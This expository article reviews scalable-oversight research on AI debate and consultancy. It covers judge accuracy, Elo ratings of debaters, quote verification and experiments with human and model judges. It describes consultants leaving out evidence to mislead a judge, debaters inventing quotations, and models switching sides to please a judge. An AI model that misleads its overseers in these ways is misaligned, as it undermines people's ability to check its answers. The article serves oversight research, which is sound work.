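# How judge accuracy changes with the strength of debaters, consultants and judges

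## The set-up: a weak judge, strong debaters and strong consultants

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. AI companies train assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. This depends on raters being able to tell true answers from false ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that when raters can't do this, training teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not the models are truthful.

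Some remedies give the rater help from AI. A second system might attack the first one's answer, or the rater might cross-examine a single system before deciding. It is hard to test whether such help makes the rater more accurate, because if nobody can check the system's answers, nobody can check the rater's verdicts either. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they already know. They choose a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who can't reliably answer the questions unaided. They then have stronger systems argue in front of the judge and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

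In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call the general design sandwiching. The model is more capable than the non-experts who try to get reliable work out of it, but less capable than the experts who could check that work properly. The experts give the non-experts no help and only grade the final result. For their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key instead of experts, as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. An answer key shows whether the judge was right, but it is a poorer guide to how much an expert could have got out of the same model. Expert graders are still used in some studies. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who can neither fully specify nor verify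 what they want steers a model, and an expert who took no part in the work compares the final document with the user's intent.

### Debate and consultancy on one question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method of oversight. In its zero-sum game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting. In the paper's example from Go, a novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play the position out and count the score.

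The paper also offers an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose a judge H can carry out only quick (polynomial-time) checks. If one agent gives H an answer with evidence x, H can settle any question of the form "is there an x that passes the check?" These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes the check whatever y the opponent gives?" With polynomially many alternating statements and perfect play on both sides, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and his co-authors present this only as an analogy. It assumes optimal debaters, whereas most of the experiments prompt existing models to debate without training them for it.

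The most important version for what follows comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). For example, suppose that in a science-fiction story, Captain Varga circles a mining station for two days without docking, and the question is why she stays away. Answer A, the correct one, is that she believes the crew has a contagious fever. Answer B is that she fears the port inspector will find contraband seed in her hold. B is wrong but plausible, because the story mentions the seed and the inspector once fined her.

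A debate on this question would go as follows.

1. The experimenters assign answer A to one debater and answer B to the other. Both can read the whole story. Their instructions are nearly identical, and neither set reveals which answer is correct. The judge gets the question and the two answers but not the story.
2. In the first round both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words, neither seeing what the other is writing. A's debater quotes a line about the station doctor, who has stopped answering calls. B's debater quotes the loading of the seed.
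3. In the second round each has read the other's opening and attacks it. A's debater quotes the sentence in which Varga dumps the seed a day before she arrives. B's debater quotes the first mate, who blames the doctor's silence on a broken antenna.
4. In the third round they defend themselves. A's debater finds the passage where Varga tells the mate that the antenna works perfectly well.
5. The judge reads the transcript and picks A or B.

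Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed an attack and then a defence. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge can also question the debaters after each round.

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, has read the story and argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge questions it between rounds. Suppose the experimenters assign it B. It opens with the seed and the old fine. When the judge asks whether Varga still had the seed when she reached the station, the consultant, whose task is to win, talks about the inspector's long memory and leaves out the line in which she dumps it, which the judge has not read. If the experimenters had assigned A, the judge would have heard about the silent doctor instead, and the two conversations can look much alike to the judge. The consultant may use 300 words a round, twice a debater's allowance,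 so the judge reads at most 900 words of argument in either protocol.

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the baseline, meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates a single expert who may be misleading them. The even split also puts the judge in the same position as in a debate, where one of the two answers is always wrong. But in ordinary use an assistant is often right much more than half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that the even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They also test open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it would have chosen itself, to see how much a protocol amplifies the stronger model's own mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses open consultancy as the simple baseline that a more elaborate protocol should improve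 on. Comparing debate with ordinary consultancy therefore measures the value of an opponent when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right, and doesn't directly show how debate compares with the way people use assistants now.

### Judge accuracy and its baselines

In debate, judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side wins just because it is the stronger model. Language model judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears on the page, so they show these judges each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

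Consultancy takes one more step. The judge doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the right answer, so the experimenters run both assignments and average them:

judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer + accuracy when it argues for the incorrect one)

Take a judge who is right on 90 questions in 100 when the consultant is defending the correct answer and on 40 in 100 when it is defending the incorrect one. Judge accuracy is 65%. The same figure comes out of the consultant's win rates, the win rate being how often the judge picks the answer the consultant argued for. Here the consultant wins 90% of the time when right and 60% when wrong, and

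judge accuracy = ½ + ½ × (win rate when right − win rate when wrong)

which again gives 65%. The second form is worth keeping in mind. A consultant who wins more often doesn't, by that fact alone, make the judge more or less accurate, since everything depends on whether the extra wins come when it is right or when it is wrong. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, no better than a coin.

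Two baselines help interpret these percentages. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the two options. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it "QA without article". Guessing should give 50% accuracy, but the experimenters measure this baseline because the story may have been in a language model's training data, or the wording of the options may hint at the answer. In the second, the judge reads the whole text and answers directly. This is a reasonable ceiling, since a judge is unlikely to do better with arguments about a story than with the story itself.

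Khan and colleagues also report how much of the distance between floor and ceiling a protocol covers, a measure they call performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone)

If a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the text and 70% after a debate, the debate has recovered half the gap.

### The hidden story and the quote tool

The reading questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether models can understand long texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The question writers read each text in full, then wrote questions with four options each. Two groups of readers answered every question. One group had unlimited time, and the other had 45 seconds, with the text on screen for 40 of them, which is enough to skim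 or to search for a keyword. Questions that most of the time-limited readers got wrong went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. The readers with unlimited time also named the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor".

This material suits debate because the answers are clear to anyone who has read the text but hard to get by glancing at it. Khan and colleagues applied a stricter filter, keeping only questions on science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. They cut the four options down to the correct answer and the best distractor. The stories date mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few human judges will have read them, and general knowledge doesn't help much with invented events. Michael and colleagues, who used the same kind of question, asked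 their judges for a probability before the arguments began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues didn't measure how accurate human judges were when given the whole text. They used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues' readers had reached on HARD questions, and expected the true ceiling to be higher because their own filter was stricter.

A debater could make things up, because the judge can't see the story. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They let agents reveal small pieces of a text or image too large for the judge, on condition that the revealed piece could not itself be a lie; two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. The quote tool meets that condition by checking quotations against the story. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, a program strips the punctuation from the passage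 and the story, puts both into lower case, and looks for an exact match. It labels the quotation verified if it finds one and unverified otherwise, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Verification shows only that the words occur in the story. B's debater can quote the loading of the seed, get it verified, and leave out what happened to the seed later. In a debate, it is up to the opponent to expose that omission, but a consultant has no opponent.

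### An information gap and a reasoning gap

In the QuALITY experiments the judge is weak because it can't see the story, which is an information gap. The strongest model judge in Khan and colleagues' main comparison is GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so it lacks only the story. A judge has a reasoning gap when it sees everything the debaters see but knows less or reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues, who call the restriction on the QuALITY judge artificial, test judges with each kind of gap. Besides reading tasks, they use what they call closed tasks, such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, which have no article to hide, and they have weaker models judge a stronger one.

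Khan and colleagues had practical reasons for preferring the information gap. A judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge given a mathematics problem can ignore the transcript and work out its own answer. Hiding the text also let them use their most capable model as a judge, which made it easier to tell good arguments from bad. But a quotation can close a gap in information without closing a gap in ability. One well-chosen sentence from the story can settle the question about Captain Varga for a judge of ordinary ability. A judge who can't follow a proof may get no further when a debater quotes the decisive step, and string matching can't show that the step is valid. People supervising a much more capable system would presumably face both gaps at once. Success on QuALITY is therefore most informative about cases where the evidence can be quoted and checked, and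 Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only differences in information.

The experiments test how judge accuracy changes as debaters or consultants get more persuasive, and as judges get better at judging. Researchers need a measure of persuasiveness that doesn't use the answer key, so they use win rates, often converted to Elo ratings like those of chess players. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. The judge's ability matters because models improve from year to year, while the people supervising them mostly don't. A protocol that worked only when the judge was nearly as able as the debaters would be of little use in the situation that prompted the research.

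## How persuasiveness is turned into an Elo rating

When debaters D1 and D2 argue over a set of questions, D1's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks D1's answer. A single run can mislead because one answer to a question is often easier to defend than the other. Khan and colleagues therefore run every match twice, with the debaters swapping answers for the second run, and average the two win rates. Suppose D1 defends the correct answer to 100 questions and wins 80 of them, then defends the incorrect answer to the same questions and wins 40. Its average win rate is 60%. Two equally good debaters would each average 50%, since each would defend the easier answer to every question once. D1 counts as more persuasive than D2 if its average win rate is above 50%.

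A consultant has no opponent, so its averaged win rate can be used directly to measure its persuasiveness. A win rate alone is not enough for debaters, because it depends on the opponent. Winning 70% of the time against a weak debater may be less impressive than winning 55% of the time against a strong one.

### Fitting the ratings

The Elo system handles this by giving each player one number. If D1 has rating E1 and D2 has rating E2, the predicted win rate of D1 is

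1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten wins for every loss. Conversely, a debater who wins a share w of its matches against an opponent is rated 400 × log10(w / (1 − w)) points higher, so the 60% in the example above corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 50 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Khan and colleagues give a rating of zero to Claude 2.1 when it writes a single argument per round with no further optimisation. A debater rated −60 is therefore weaker than this baseline, but the rating doesn't measure how well it argues in absolute terms.

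To get win rates for a whole field of debaters, researchers use cross-play, in which different debaters argue against each other. A "debater" here means a model together with a way of using it. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, mainly by varying how many candidate arguments the model wrote before a second model picked the most persuasive one. Twenty debaters make 190 possible pairs, and every match meant debating 291 questions with both assignments, so playing all of them would have been expensive. They ran a Swiss-style tournament instead:

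1. They ranked the 20 debaters by their results in smaller preliminary tournaments.
2. Each debater played the closest one in the ranking that it had not yet met. The winner got a point.
3. They sorted the ranking again by points and repeated the pairing.

The usual rule is five rounds for 20 players. The tournament stopped after four rounds and 40 matches because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round would not have been worth it.

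The tournament uses points only to pair opponents. The ratings are chosen to minimize the total squared error between predicted and actual win rates across all 40 matches. Usually no set of ratings fits perfectly. For example, if debater X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, X should be rated about 140 points above Z and beat Z 69% of the time. If X actually beats Z only 60% of the time, the best compromise spaces the three about 48 points apart and predicts win rates of 57%, 57% and 63%. Elo ratings treat persuasiveness as a single scale, so they can't show when one debater's style works especially well against a particular opponent. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since Khan and colleagues got the same rankings with TrueSkill, a rating system that also estimates the uncertainty in each rating.

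Kenton and colleagues follow the same approach, with changes that affect how their ratings compare with those of Khan and colleagues. Their formula divides the rating difference by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 61% rather than 64%. Multiplying their rating differences by 0.8 puts them on the scale used by Khan and colleagues. They fit the ratings by maximum likelihood, which they found worked better with few games; they had 512 debates spread over five debaters and several tasks. Their debaters also gave only an opening argument, with no chance to rebut. So even after rescaling, a 100-point lead doesn't mean the same thing in both studies, because the games, opponents and judges differ.

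### The correct-answer advantage

The aggregate rating pools a debater's performance over correct and incorrect assignments. It can't show whether the judge is learning the truth, since a debater could climb the ranking by getting better at defending either kind of answer. To separate them, researchers use the answer key after the debates are over and treat each debater as two players, one who always defends the correct answer and one who always defends the incorrect answer. Kenton and colleagues' five debaters become ten players in this way. Each debater then has a correct rating C and an incorrect rating I. When D1 defends the correct answer against D2, the predicted chance that the judge picks the correct answer is

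1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400))

In self-play, two copies of one debater argue against each other, so C and I belong to the same debater. Write A for the correct-answer advantage, C − I. The judge is right whenever the copy defending the correct answer wins, and therefore

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

With no Elo advantage, the judge is right 50% of the time. An advantage of 100 points raises this to 64%, 200 points to 76%, 300 to 85% and 400 to 91%, so each additional 100 points adds less.

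This formula does not use the aggregate rating. The table illustrates this with four invented debaters. Its third column gives the midpoint of the two ratings, which is roughly what the aggregate rating would be.

| Debater | Correct rating / incorrect rating | Midpoint | Advantage A | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 / −50 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Q | 150 / 50 | 100 | 100 | 64% |
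| R | 200 / 0 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| S | 120 / 80 | 100 | 40 | 56% |

Q, R and S are all more persuasive than P. Compared with watching two copies of P, a judge would be equally accurate watching two copies of Q, more accurate watching two of R, and less accurate watching two of S. Training or selecting debaters for persuasiveness helps the judge only if A grows along with the aggregate rating, which the Elo system does not guarantee. In experiments on the QuALITY reading task, Khan and colleagues found that A did grow with the aggregate rating.

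Selecting debaters for a large A, or for high judge accuracy, requires an answer key and can reward debaters for conceding. Models trained to be honest tend to concede when they have to defend a false answer, even when their instructions forbid it. A debater that conceded every time it was wrong would produce a judge accuracy of 100%, but Khan and colleagues call such a protocol useless when there are no labels and the model itself doesn't know the right answer. They saw a mild version of this while testing prompts. When they gave the incorrect debater special advice on how to deceive, accuracy went up, usually because the debater then admitted to defending the wrong answer. To avoid rewarding concessions, they tune prompts on the aggregate rating, which falls when a debater concedes and loses, and give both debaters the same instructions.

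The formula for judge accuracy also gives a prediction that can be tested. No debater met itself in the tournament, so A has to be inferred from matches between different debaters. Suppose D1's correct rating is 150 points above D2's incorrect rating, D3's correct rating is 100 points above D2's incorrect rating, and D3's correct rating is 50 points above D1's incorrect rating. Then D1's advantage A must be 150 − 100 + 50 = 100 points. If D1 argues differently against a copy of itself than against D2 and D3, using these 100 points in the formula will give the wrong accuracy. So Khan and colleagues ran self-play debates separately, on 400 questions that the tournament had not used, and measured the judge's accuracy.

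### The judge's part in a rating

A judge decides who wins each debate, so a debater's rating also depends on the judge. In one tournament matchup, GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 32 arguments, faced the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing the best of eight. GPT-4-Turbo won 82% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, 75% when Claude 2.1 was the judge and 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Taken alone, those win rates would put the two debaters about 260, 190 or 145 points apart.

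Changing the judge can change the order of the debaters as well as the distance between them. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth of 20 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. GPT-4-Turbo also picked the most persuasive of the 16 arguments, so the selection favoured arguments that appealed to it, and Khan and colleagues suspect that this explains the change in rank. A rating therefore partly reflects how closely the selection matched the judge's preferences.

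Some of those preferences have little to do with the quality of an argument. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and found that GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave clearly higher ratings to the longer arguments. They had already seen that debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but the revisions were also longer, so they couldn't tell whether the changes or the added length had persuaded the judge. They therefore asked for about 100 words and rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150.

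Length bias can raise a rating without helping the judge. If 200 extra words add 50 points to both the correct and the incorrect rating, the aggregate rating rises by about 50 and A does not change. In self-play, both copies write at the same length, so the bias largely cancels out.

A more serious bias was that, under the first version of the judge's instructions, model judges believed quotations marked as unverified just as readily as verified ones. When Khan and colleagues changed the verification marks in finished transcripts for 150 questions, the judge's accuracy stayed the same. A debater could have gained rating points with such a judge by inventing evidence, which would most help the side that had none. After they rewrote the instructions, accuracy rose when the incorrect debater's quotations lost their verified status and fell when the correct debater's did, as it should.

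A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. Kenton and colleagues speculate that this is why their two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. The evidence is thin because both judges were Gemini models, with no outside judge for comparison, and the expected rating was an impression based on the models' overall capabilities. Khan and colleagues, who used judges from two companies, found no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly, and the results for Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 showed the opposite.

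All of these judges are language models, and their ratings may not carry over to people. Khan and colleagues tested this with two of their weaker debaters. In ratings pooled over the model judges, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 scored 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 scored −60, a gap at which the first should win about 69% of the time. With human judges the two produced very similar results, and Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. Their debate results give only limited support for this, because similar accuracy in self-play shows that two debaters have similar advantages, and debaters with very different aggregate ratings can have the same advantage, like P and Q in the table. The consultancy results are better evidence, because human judges' choices in consultancy measure persuasion directly. But no human judge saw these two debaters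 argue against each other, so we still don't know how far apart people would rate them.

The debate format also affects the ratings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying and has the last word. Four models debated moral dilemmas and other contested questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Each debater opened half the time, so this bias didn't favour either one overall, but the ratings still depended on the format. GPT-4o was 53 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous debates and 6 points behind it in sequential ones.

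### When debaters argue against their own beliefs

That study mainly aimed to separate two possible reasons for the correct-answer advantage, because a debater assigned the incorrect answer is usually also arguing for something it doesn't believe. Irving and colleagues proposed that debate works because lying is hard. If so, disbelief should weaken a debater, rather than the answer being false, and a debater who sincerely held a false view might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth.

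Carro and colleagues therefore used questions with no agreed answer. They asked each model 300 such questions, five times each, and took its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each pair of models debated every question with the sides assigned both ways. The ratings used the same 400-point formula as Khan and colleagues', but each model counted as two players, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it.

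All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, but the size of the gap varied widely and did not simply follow overall strength. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 had almost the same rating when arguing for their own views. o3's overall rating was about 100 points higher because Claude Sonnet 4's rating fell much more when it had to argue the other side. Consultants were also more persuasive when they argued for their own view.

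Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their own data make it hard to dismiss another explanation, which is that the debaters and the judge may mostly share the same opinions. A debater would then do better on the side it believes, even if disbelief didn't make it argue any worse, because the judge already leans towards that side. In simultaneous debates the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it, so it seems to have had firm views of its own. Some of the questions are also not very contested, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. Having the debaters swap sides doesn't remove this problem, because splitting the ratings by belief still puts the easier side into one rating and the harder side into the other.

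In a second test in the study, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. The side whose arguments looked better on their own lost more debates, which is also what one would expect if the judge's prior opinion decided many of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the study used a single judge and Carro and colleagues call their way of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

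The models' choice of side also shows that they don't always treat their own view as the easiest one to persuade a judge of. When Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with it and let it choose a side, it often switched to the side the judge would presumably prefer. Without that description, it rarely switched. The actual judge was not given this character and was told to be objective.

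In reading tasks, a positive A is hard to interpret because the correct answer is nearly always the one the debater believes. Gemini Pro 1.5, the main debater in Kenton and colleagues' study, chose the correct answer by itself on 88% of the questions in tasks with an article. On such questions, A could be positive because the evidence in the text favours the correct answer whatever the debater thinks, or because the debater is reluctant to argue for what it takes to be false. If the text is the main cause, A should stay positive when a debater is sincerely mistaken. If belief is the main cause, A should shrink or even become negative on the questions that the stronger model gets wrong, which are the ones where a judge most needs help.

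## Stronger debaters and judge accuracy on reading comprehension

Michael and colleagues had found that debates between people helped a judge who couldn't see the story, but got no positive results with language models as debaters. In experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues did get positive results with language models, and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

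The 20 debaters in the tournament were given no extra training and were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with different amounts of drafting and revising.

### How the debaters became more persuasive

The main method was best-of-N sampling. In each round it worked as follows.

1. The debater wrote N versions of its argument, with N as high as 32.
2. The quote tool marked the quotations in every version as verified or unverified.
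3. A preference model, which hadn't seen the story, read each version next to a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The experimenters recorded how probable it thought the debater's answer was.
4. The version with the highest probability went into the transcript, and the judge never saw the others.

The dummy reply was necessary because both debaters wrote at the same time, so the opponent's real argument didn't exist yet. Because GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main judge, best-of-N in effect tested several drafts on the judge beforehand and used the one it rated most convincing. This selection didn't use the answer key and worked the same way for both sides.

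Some debaters used critique-and-refinement, with or without best-of-N. A critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of the argument, a preference model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument in response. This also raised ratings, but best-of-N raised them more for the same number of model calls.

Each further increase in the number of drafts helped less. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude 2.1 choosing from four drafts beat itself with a single draft 60% of the time, and choosing from 16 beat choosing from four 56% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo was the debater, 16 drafts beat four only 53% of the time, and 16 and 32 drafts won almost equally often. Khan and colleagues suspect their settings partly caused this plateau beyond 16 drafts. To get 32 different drafts, they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and this may have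 made the drafts too varied to be good.

### From persuasiveness to accuracy

Khan and colleagues compared each debater's aggregate rating with GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge when two copies of that debater argued against each other on 400 separate questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher aggregate rating. Debaters also had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the incorrect one, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings.

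Accuracy rose too, even though the experimenters had selected arguments only for their effect on the judge. Khan and colleagues call this "weak evidence" for Irving and colleagues' conjecture that debate between perfect players would produce true answers. The evidence is weak partly because these debaters were far from perfect.

A second reason for caution is that the ratings mix persuasiveness with general ability. GPT-4-Turbo debaters took the top three places with every judge, and with GPT-4-Turbo as judge the five GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters took the bottom five. A more capable model presumably also understands the story better, so judges might do better with it for reasons that have little to do with selection for persuasiveness. Best-of-N helps separate the two because it changes which arguments a model presents without changing the model. When Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N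 versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with the win rate. The trend is therefore less likely to reflect only the weakness of GPT-3.5-Turbo, though this comparison covers just two models.

The trend also depends on which model selects the debaters' arguments. Khan and colleagues repeated the runs using GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant, as the preference model. GPT-4-Turbo was then less accurate as a judge, and the link between rating and accuracy was weaker. They didn't run a new tournament, so the ratings came from debaters whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had selected, which may partly explain the weaker link. In the main experiment, accuracy also rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, so the trend doesn't require the preference model and the judge to be the same.

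The study's best-known figures come from a smaller set of 47 questions that Khan and colleagues gave to both model and human judges. Model judges were 76% accurate after a debate between GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Under the Elo formula for self-play, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct answer, and 88% to about 350. Each of the 47 questions is worth about two percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gaps. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge without the story and one with it.

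### Human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a crowdworking platform and trained them on easier questions about magazine articles, showing them the correct answer after each judgement. They kept 21 of them, based on how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They didn't use accuracy on the hard questions, because someone who needs scalable oversight wouldn't have the answers to those. They later found that selecting by accuracy would have given a very similar ranking.

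The judges made 953 judgements in the main test and were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. They gave each answer a confidence of up to 95%. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their judgements, and 94% of these were correct. If anything, they were underconfident. Pooling the judgements of several people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

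Khan and colleagues measured the 60% human baseline on a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain compares accuracy on different questions. The baseline is also above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the wording of the options sometimes gave the answer away. The 89% ceiling, which they took from Pang and colleagues' readers, is uncertain too. It implies that human judges recovered 97% of the gap between baseline and ceiling (28 of 29 points), which is hard to believe for people who read only a few hundred words of argument from each side. Khan and colleagues themselves think the true ceiling is higher.

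### Weaker debaters in front of people

These results do not show that human judges also become more accurate as debaters get stronger. To test weaker debaters with human judges, Khan and colleagues chose two that had much lower ratings in the model-judged tournament: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main test was rated 141. Human judges made 519 judgements on 32 new questions debated by the two weaker models.

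Human judges were less accurate in debates with either weak debater than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so their results give the trend some support. But their accuracy was about the same with the two weak debaters. If it followed the model judges' ratings, it should have differed more between those two, which were 139 points apart, than between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, which were 62 points apart. Instead, the whole drop was between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

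Earlier experiments with human judges don't show whether accuracy rises steadily with debater strength. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller ones before the main test, starting with GPT-4 debaters that wrote a single draft and later using various amounts of selection. Across these and the main test, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used new questions, because people remember the old ones, and the prompts and word limits also changed, so best-of-N could have had a modest benefit or none. The human results therefore show that people judged better with GPT-4-Turbo debaters than with two weaker models, while the smooth rise across 20 debaters was measured with model judges.

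### Why the correct side might gain more

The most natural explanation for the trend is that the story contains better evidence for the correct answer. A debater defending the correct answer can win by finding the right passage, while a debater defending the wrong one has only passages that look relevant. If stronger debaters are better at finding passages, the correct side should benefit more.

In one published transcript, the question is whether a girl called Teena and her friend Eddie go prospecting for uranium on a hike or he teaches her about isotopes on the way. The debater arguing for the isotope lesson, which was the wrong answer, quoted lines in which Eddie explains how an atomic pile works. Its opponent quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is, which placed the explanation at a dinner after the hike. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.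 The quote tool had verified the misleading lines because they do occur in the story, and the judge needed the second quotation to see that they were irrelevant.

Weaker debaters were more likely than stronger ones to invent quotations or repeat ones they had already used. GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotations, and both best-of-N and critique-and-refinement increased the average number of verified quotations for every base model. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

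To test how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo debaters could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. The judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate with quotations alone, much less accurate with the usual mixture, and least accurate with arguments alone. So on this task, adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side on balance. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because a list of quotations is unnatural for a person to judge and further from how people use language models.

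This result complicates the claim that more persuasive debaters help the judge. A debater can become more persuasive by finding better evidence or by writing better prose, and the comparison suggests that prose without evidence mostly helps the debater defending the wrong answer. In the tournament, the more persuasive debaters also quoted better. Khan and colleagues ran the comparison with only one strength of debater, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would still rise with persuasiveness without quotations. They expect debate to need some kind of verifiable evidence, because otherwise a debater could invent a story to fit the wrong answer.

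Khan and colleagues also read the 12% of debates in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and labelled the causes of each mistake. Many mistakes had more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Share of wrong judgements in debates |
|---|---|
| The correct debater chose its quotations badly | 67% |
| The correct debater didn't respond properly to its opponent | 26% |
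| Quotations could hardly show that the answer was correct | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The answer depended on large inferences from the text | 14% |

In one of these debates, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both aliens in disguise, one looking for a supply of meat and the other scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. Each debater quoted a different alien's speech and insisted that Paul was the speaker. In the story, Paul responds to the tourist scout by frowning and worrying about all the good meat that a war would spoil, which shows that he is the one looking for meat. The debater defending the correct answer quoted the same speech in all three rounds but never quoted that reply, and the judge leaned towards the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

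Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. If so, the trend could continue, since a better debater would have found Paul's reply. But better debaters wouldn't remove every error in the table. They can do little about an inattentive judge, and they may not help much with answers that a short quotation can't establish.

Another result in the study fits the explanation less well. When the preference model scored the 16 drafts for each argument, its scores varied much more for the incorrect side. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that a debater with the wrong answer has many poor arguments available, which best-of-N removes. On its own, this would help the incorrect side more and shrink the correct-answer advantage. The advantage grew in debate, so something must have outweighed this effect.

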